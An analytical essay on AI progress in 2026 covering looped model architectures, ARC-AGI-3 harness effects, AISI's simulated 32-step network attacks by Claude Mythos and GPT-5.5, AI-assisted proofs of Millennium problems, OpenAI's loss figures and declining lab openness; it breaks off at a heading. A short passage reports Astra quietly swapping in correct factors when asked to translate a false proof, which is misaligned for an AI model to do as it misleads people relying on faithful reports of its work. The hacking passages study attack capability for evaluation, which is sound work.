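OpenAI has not said why it would use looping, so any explanation is conjecture. It may have found a version that saves compute. Results in this research depend heavily on design details. When Schwethelm and colleagues let two parallel streams of information pass between the loops, φ rose from 0.45 to 0.65 in a smaller set of runs, and the models with two passes matched or beat the ordinary ones at some budgets. The comparison is somewhat biased towards looping, because the ordinary models did not get the same improvement. A common shortcut that trains only on the last few passes lowered φ to 0.38.

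A laboratory that can run many large tests could well have found a better recipe than the public ones. OpenAI is unlikely to have copied the recipe in *SMELT*, because the paper is dated 10 August 2026, less than four weeks before Astra's release. If Astra does use a similar design, several groups probably reached it independently, since Nanbeige and Loopie, a series of looped models from July 2026, also use two passes. But unpublished improvements could explain almost any choice of design, so the case for a better private recipe remains weak without evidence from inside OpenAI.

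A more specific motive for looping is better reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues found in 2025 that, at equal compute, looped models predicted text less well than ordinary ones but did disproportionately well on reasoning tasks. *Beyond Parameters*, also from 2025, found that repeating layers improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged (Raschka describes the experiments). Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters that matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests, using the same training compute but more calculation per answer. OpenAI might accept slightly worse text prediction for such gains. But Schwethelm and colleagues saw no consistent difference in reasoning at the small amounts of compute they used, and consider the question unresolved.

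Looping also increases the computation needed for each token, so a model with a fixed amount of computation can write fewer reasoning steps. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this trade-off is why a laboratory would choose a few passes instead of hundreds. Astra needs fewer tokens than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy. However, as Raschka notes, Sol also needs fewer tokens than Luna, a smaller model in the same family, so shorter reasoning is not a sign of looping.

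A shortage of training text could be another reason to use looping. Compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly have to train on the same text more than once, and large models then start to memorise it. Looping adds depth without adding parameters that could store the text. When Chen and colleagues at New York University and Q Labs trained models ten times on the same 100 million tokens, a looped model matched the best loss of an ordinary transformer with 2.2 times less compute. This is the largest saving in any of these studies, but Kimi K2 was trained on about 150,000 times as much text. It is unknown whether Astra's developers were short enough of text for this to matter.

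Saving memory is probably the weakest reason for a company with large data centres to use looped models. *Parcae* (2026) reports that looped models can match the quality of ordinary ones up to twice their size, which is useful on a phone. In a data centre, though, many users can share one copy of the parameters. The keys and values take up separate memory for each user, and looping doesn't reduce it.

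Saving parameters can still help indirectly. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) concede that with *N* times the compute, developers usually do better with *N* times the parameters than with *N* loops. They claim that Loopie overcomes this and beats ordinary models trained with the same compute. According to *SMELT*, they matched training time instead of FLOP and used the memory they saved to make the network wider. Researchers are also still studying how many passes work best. *Looping Beyond Twice* (October 2026) compares small models with up to six passes, using fewer experts per token to keep the compute nearly equal.

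The most plausible motive seems to be a modest saving in compute together with better reasoning. OpenAI would only need to have tested public researchers' ideas at a scale those researchers couldn't afford, not to know anything fundamentally different.

### How far Astra was off trend

Whatever design Astra has, its nearest rival reached about the same overall level at the same time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra, scored 165 on the ECI, compared with Astra's 167. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. On a separate index of general ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) found the two models tied, with Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol and about 60% cheaper per task than Fable 5.1.

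Outside mathematics and hacking, Astra's most striking result came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without explaining the rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test. With the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

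Astra's parameters were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference comes from how much of its earlier work the model could reuse. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, not with the 99.9% that many people used.

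The Next Web's headline goes too far in the other direction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations affected its earlier models. Tripling Sol's 7.8% gives about 23%, far below Astra's 99.9%, so a similar harness alone cannot account for Astra's result. Astra also turned the games into compact logical rules and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called the model "a meaningful step change".

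The improvement was fast, but comparing Astra only with Sol exaggerates it. The best score on the benchmark rose from about 0.5% at its release in March 2026 to about 30%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in late July, or roughly seven points a month. Astra's 62.7% added another 33 points in six weeks, which would have taken between four and five months at the earlier rate. A discontinuity would require a jump equal to several years of progress, although the benchmark was only six months old, so there was hardly any earlier trend for comparison.

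## Sudden gains in hacking and mathematics in 2026

AI models improved at least as abruptly at hacking and mathematics in 2026 as Astra did at unfamiliar puzzles. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a long simulated attack on a company network. Between May and November, models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics. The hacking result looks mostly like a moderate acceleration that appeared dramatic because the scoring was all-or-nothing. There is more reason to think that the mathematics results reflect an underlying change in the models, because the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026 after years of slow progress.

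### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simulation The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

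In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos result within weeks, so OpenAI had almost certainly been working towards this level before Anthropic announced its model.

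The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say how it would do against good defences. The scores also depend on how many tokens a model can use. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit.

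Mythos stood out much less on shorter exercises. It completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored in a similar range.

### How far the hacking results were off trend

AISI also estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

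The tests had become too easy to show clearly how far above the trend the models were. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos completed all six every time, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before Mythos, at 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about 5.5 doublings, or 26 months at the February rate. Since only about six of those months had passed, the tests could show a model to be at most about 20 months ahead of schedule, and could not have confirmed a discontinuity of several years.

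Progress looks steadier on broader measures. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and adding Mythos shortened this only to 4 months. Others have argued that Mythos was also near trend on the ECI. This is compatible with a sudden gain in hacking, which is only a small part of that index. The ECI is also too imprecise to rule out a modest jump. At the rate its top score rose between GPT-5 and Astra, about 1.3 points a month, the uncertainty interval around a single score covers about seven months of progress.

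### How steady gains become sudden ones

The length of the attack explains much of the apparent suddenness. If each of the 32 steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is *p*³²:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 94% | 14% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 98% turns a model that almost never finishes into one that finishes about half the time. This is a fivefold reduction in errors, but it does not require a break in the trend. Under these simple assumptions, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. If error rates halve every 4.7 months, a fivefold reduction takes about 11 months.

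The average number of completed steps gives a rough estimate of how much better Mythos was than Opus 4.6. If an attempt ends at the first failed step, the average is

*p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*).

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a reliability of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. The error rate per step therefore fell from 4.7% to 2.4%, close to one halving. On the February trend, this improvement would have taken nearly five months, but Anthropic released the two models about two months apart. By this estimate Mythos arrived roughly three months early, which is a real acceleration but far less than a jump of several years.

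The same reliabilities imply that Opus 4.6 should have finished 22% of its attempts and Mythos 46%, whereas the actual results were none and 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to reject the simple model on this basis, but real attacks certainly do not consist of 32 equal and independent steps. Independence fails in several ways:

- Some steps are much harder than others. If 31 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of finishing is about 29%, and nearly all further improvement has to come from that one step. The first version of Mythos failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in one part of the simulation.
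- A model can notice a failure and try again. If a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, one retry raises the reliability of a step from 90% to 99% and the chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. Larger token budgets leave room for more retries.
- Failures can have a common cause. Suppose a model understands the network in half its attempts and then never fails, but misunderstands it in the other half and gets only 80% of steps right. The average reliability is still 90%, yet the model finishes half of its attempts.

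A higher completion rate can therefore come from fewer errors at every step, from one new skill, or from greater persistence. Only the first is the steady improvement assumed in the table. Results for each step, rather than totals, would help distinguish these causes.

### The earlier dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about this in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Several smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

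Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* When they scored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, instead of accepting only perfect answers, the sudden rise became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that the loss on some tasks improved while the score was still flat.

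The 2023 paper was right that a sharp rise in a score is poor evidence of a sharp change in the model. In the 32-step attack, the average number of steps completed rose more gradually, from 16 to 22, while the number of completed attacks went from none to three. But finding a gradual measure afterwards does little to help forecasters, who need to know in advance which measure to follow and at what value the useful ability will appear. Smooth improvement in an attacker's error rate also does not reduce the harm to a company whose network the attacker has taken over.

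### The Riemann hypothesis and the check by computer

The mathematical results began on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all lie on a single line. These points determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line.

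Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, instead of a conventional paper. A small program called a kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, something can be wrong only if the kernel has a bug, the proof relies on extra assumptions, or the formal statement differs from the intended theorem.

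Outsiders tested all of these possibilities within days. The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and that two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved correct. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a Hong Kong report, adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and that two tools matched the theorem to the definition already in Mathlib. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) says that a few repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but that the completed ones had found no errors. The theorem is very unlikely to be false.

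Mathematicians are still far from fully understanding the proof. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admitted that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation, but no journal had published a complete account by early December. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, had not decided how to treat the proof. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

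The proof surprised almost everyone. In August, Anthropic had said that Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a weaker result about the zeros. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the company did not expect the same methods to lead to a proof. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

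Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If it is correct, the solution will be another case of multiple discovery.

### OpenAI's mathematical results

Outsiders have checked OpenAI's results less thoroughly. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof constructs a smooth three-dimensional flow that breaks down in finite time. OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and a version in Lean.

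The written proof and the Lean code do not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found, for example, that one bound in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its conclusion by a different calculation. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

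In a school-level example, Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to translate a false proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The kernel accepted it, although the argument Astra was supposed to translate was wrong.

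The Navier–Stokes result is also narrower than the headline suggests, because the proof uses an external force acting on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording allows this, but many mathematicians care more about the case without such a force, which remains open. This account of the dispute comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which relays an article from Scientific American.

Others were also close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Alpöge, building on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster posted about their progress hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were near a solution. Buckmaster suspects that the company benefited from work he had done with its coding tool,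 Codex, which OpenAI denies. Experts who later read the proof increasingly think that it does not follow Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which supports OpenAI's claim to have found its own argument. Even so, OpenAI knew where to spend its computing power because it had heard that a solution was near.

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is consistent. Five outside physicists convened by the company said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean statement corresponds to the problem. They published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to fully understand. The second half of the problem, the mass gap, remains unsolved.

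This proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the ideas had been available for decades, and the field mainly lacked people who could complete a very long argument. A model that makes fewer errors per step would have its greatest advantage on this kind of problem.

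The least checked results are in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, which cover 372 groups of related results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. It had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the total, don't establish the error rate, because OpenAI found these mistakes itself and outsiders have hardly begun to read the rest.

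The release includes a claimed proof by OpenAI's model that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The Riemann hypothesis also rules out zeros there, so Alpöge's proof confirms the statement, but it does not establish whether the model's argument is sound.

The gains in mathematics were sudden partly because OpenAI tries its models on many problems at once. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The 372 groups of results therefore correspond very roughly to one success in eleven. A laboratory that tries each new model on thousands of unsolved problems will get hundreds of solutions at once when a model can first solve a tenth of them. Mathematicians working on one problem at a time would have taken years to make the same gain.

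### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered an explanation for the results. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that the loss on held-out text is the best single measure of it. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which the company had previously kept secret:

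| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

The probabilities are geometric means and assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. A small change in average loss can make a large difference over a long document because the differences in probability compound, as the steps of an attack do. On a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does. This does not show that proofs become three million times easier, because writing a proof is a different task from predicting a given text.

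OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year when the 0.76 model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company claimed in September to have resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, probably with this model. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

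The loss fell unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the figures on his site thezvi, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. If he is right, most of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 happened in 2026. Pachocki also describes a steep acceleration that year. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

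If the figures are sound, a hidden measure improved much faster than before, so the jump in mathematics was not just an effect of scoring. Pachocki's explanation is plausible, because a laboratory can work for years on a new method or data centre and see all the benefit in its next few models. But OpenAI has not said which research or how much compute was responsible, so outsiders cannot tell whether the acceleration came from a new idea or from a much larger training run.

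### How much the loss figures can explain

The series' biggest weakness is that it leaves out reasoning training. Pachocki acknowledges that chains of thought greatly increase a model's abilities without reducing its loss. The loss hardly changed in the years when OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the jump in competition mathematics.

Mowshowitz reads GPT-4.5's loss as similar to GPT-5.5's, although GPT-4.5 came out more than a year earlier, in February 2025. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack, whereas AISI found no model before April 2025 that could complete a single expert-level hacking exercise. Two models with about the same loss can have very different abilities, and the difference presumably comes from training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 also makes the acceleration look less abrupt, because this unusually large model had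 already given OpenAI a much lower loss than GPT-4's in early 2025, at a higher cost, before the company's main models caught up.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code. Its staff had earlier explained, in a discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, that this code is not on the internet, so a model cannot have memorised it. But skill at predicting one company's code is not the same as general ability. Pachocki concedes that the measure is a poor guide for GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on, and says he chose it because OpenAI relies on it most.

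Part of the curve's shape may be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 1.00. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, which is not clear, the change would hide progress and make the curve look flat just before the steep part. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

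Comparisons between companies have the same problem, because each company uses its own tokenizer and test text. Microsoft avoided it by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, which Microsoft says is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other laboratories do not have access to OpenAI's text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the length of the original text and so does not depend on how a tokenizer splits it. Anthropic has published no comparable figures, so nobody outside the company can check whether the model behind the Riemann proof had also reached a loss of about 0.76.

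Even a perfectly measured loss would be difficult to interpret, because some of it is unavoidable. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable loss if the unavoidable part is 0.5, but 71% if it is 0.7. Pachocki says that nobody knows how large the unavoidable part is, and he expects small reductions to bring larger gains in ability as the loss approaches it.

He also matched abilities to losses only after the abilities had appeared, and three examples are too few to establish a rule. Everything else about OpenAI's models was improving at the same time, so the loss may partly stand in for better reasoning training and more compute per answer. He forecasts further transformative abilities at the next stage, at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This is a better test, but it is incomplete because he says he does not know what those abilities will be.

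## How ideas spread as laboratories publish less

OpenAI was unusual in publishing its loss figures, because the leading laboratories now disclose very little about how they train their models. OpenAI could build its first GPT model in 2018 because Google had published the transformer. To follow a rival today, a laboratory relies more on papers from open-weight developers, on new employees, on the knowledge that something can be done, and on the outputs of the rival's own model. Ideas still spread quickly in these ways. Open-weight models have recently matched new closed models within about three to nine months of release, although the leading laboratory may have had its result for months before releasing it.

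### The retreat from publication

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's abilities and limitations, but OpenAI withheld its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The report's account of how GPT-4 was built said only that it was a transformer that OpenAI had trained on public and licensed text and then adjusted using human feedback. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* describes growing criticism from researchers, who complained that the 98-page report was not open in any meaningful way.

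Other companies became more secretive too. For about a decade they had attracted academics by promising they could keep publishing. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, reports that top AI companies were now asking employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic said it still published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities.

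In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

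Meta's position on open models has changed more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for them, citing privacy, outside scrutiny and the improvements other people could contribute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts press reports that Meta later discussed abandoning its open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth for a closed model, and planned to keep the weights of its next generation private as well. By April 2026, according to the same paper, Meta apparently intended to offer open versions of that generation "eventually".

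Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without the training code and only 4 with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models.

The other project scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This probably overstates the change, because the researchers made some criteria stricter and added others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also lists four companies new to the index: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been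 about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies covered in both years scored lower, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

### Competition, misuse and the critics

Laboratories most readily cite competition as their reason for publishing less. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company had kept GPT-4's details secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI also cited the safety implications of large models, and said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

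The safety argument is strongest for model weights. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Albergotti, warns that skilled attackers can download an open model, disable its safety features and adapt it for abuse. The argument is weaker for papers. A training method can help a reckless group build a dangerous model, but the group also needs a lot of compute, and a parameter count is hardly any use to an attacker. Competition is the more convincing explanation for most of what the laboratories stopped disclosing.

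Critics answer that the companies are using up a shared stock of ideas without adding to it. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the startup Imbue, said that the most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or universities. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard doubts that DeepMind would release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under its new rules. Less than a year later, Isomorphic Labs kept the successor to AlphaFold 3 to itself, so her prediction has held up fairly well, although Isomorphic is a separate company.

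Secrecy can also leave a good idea unused, because the company that had it may not recognise its value. IBM conceived the RISC processor, a chip with a simpler set of instructions, in 1975 and set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley heard about it five years later and spent years developing it with government money. RISC processors now run in practically every smartphone. If IBM had kept the idea secret, Berkeley might have found it anyway, but nobody can say when.

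An embargo sets other groups back much less than permanent secrecy does. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a group that gets every idea six months late needs about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as much compute as a group that gets them immediately. That is small compared with the tenfold differences in compute between companies. Groups lose more from the ideas that other laboratories never publish and from not hearing about failed experiments, which are rarely worth a paper.

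### What open-weight developers still publish

Detailed papers now come largely from companies that also release their models' weights. DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, and a form of attention that saves memory. Moonshot explained how it had adapted Muon to large models. Anyone can read these papers, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have far more compute to apply them. Buck and Anders, writing for the safety research organisation Redwood Research in *How useful is the information you get*, think that open-weight models reveal much of what outsiders would want to know about current training, including reinforcement learning. The developers keep some details secret, such as the mix of training data.

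DeepSeek's low transparency score doesn't necessarily contradict this, because companies also earn points on the index for disclosing where their data came from, how people use their products and how they monitor them. A company can describe an algorithm in full and still lose most of those points. The algorithm matters more for the spread of technical ideas.

This source could disappear because it depends on decisions by a few companies. After R1's success, several other Chinese laboratories also released open weights, and Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason. By April 2026, however, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases.

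### What employees take with them

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). Nolan reports that in June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Thirteen of the 29 people listed as authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind.

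These figures show that people with valuable knowledge move often, but they don't show what those people pass on. An employee who respects a confidentiality agreement can't hand over code or results, but still remembers which approaches failed.

Companies can also slow the spread of ideas by delaying employees' moves to rivals. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that stop some DeepMind employees from joining a rival for months, and some senior researchers for a year, while Google keeps paying them. After a year, much of what they know about specific models is out of date, but their general experience is still useful.

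Restrictions on publishing may also encourage people to leave. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, notes that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter rules. DeepMind hired about twelve people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence that the rules caused departures, because current and former staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the shift from open-ended research to products. If the rules did contribute, a laboratory that stops its researchers from publishing loses some of its secrets when they resign.

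When researchers change jobs, the leading laboratories benefit at least as much as those trying to catch up. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French company, but the leading companies also recruit from universities and from each other. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

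### Demonstrations and distillation

Epoch AI compares the effect of a public demonstration to that of the first four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched. Its main examples are RoseTTAFold and the reasoning models that followed o1, although in both cases the followers had more information than the demonstration alone.

A laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need a new training run, which might take three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would need far fewer experiments if they could simply copy what works.

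Distillation gives followers a more direct way to catch up. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5,000 for each of 800,000 examples. If the accusation is right, MiniMax had far more text than it needed to transfer one skill, but the amount of text does not show how much its models improved.

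The Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 give a better idea of the benefit:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

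Judged by the science questions, distillation saved several times the pretraining compute. Judged by MATH, the set of competition problems, it saved a factor of hundreds or more. The large difference suggests that distillation transfers some skills far better than others. Across a broad range of tests, Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times but does not close it. (In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.)

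Small distilled models lose much of the original model's ability, and distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but less well elsewhere. A laboratory that distills another's model still has to run its own reinforcement learning to get good results on a wide range of tasks. The leading laboratories can make distillation less useful to others by reserving their best models for themselves or for selected customers. That would reduce their revenue, whereas withholding a paper loses them no sales.

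### The MIT study of "secret sauce"

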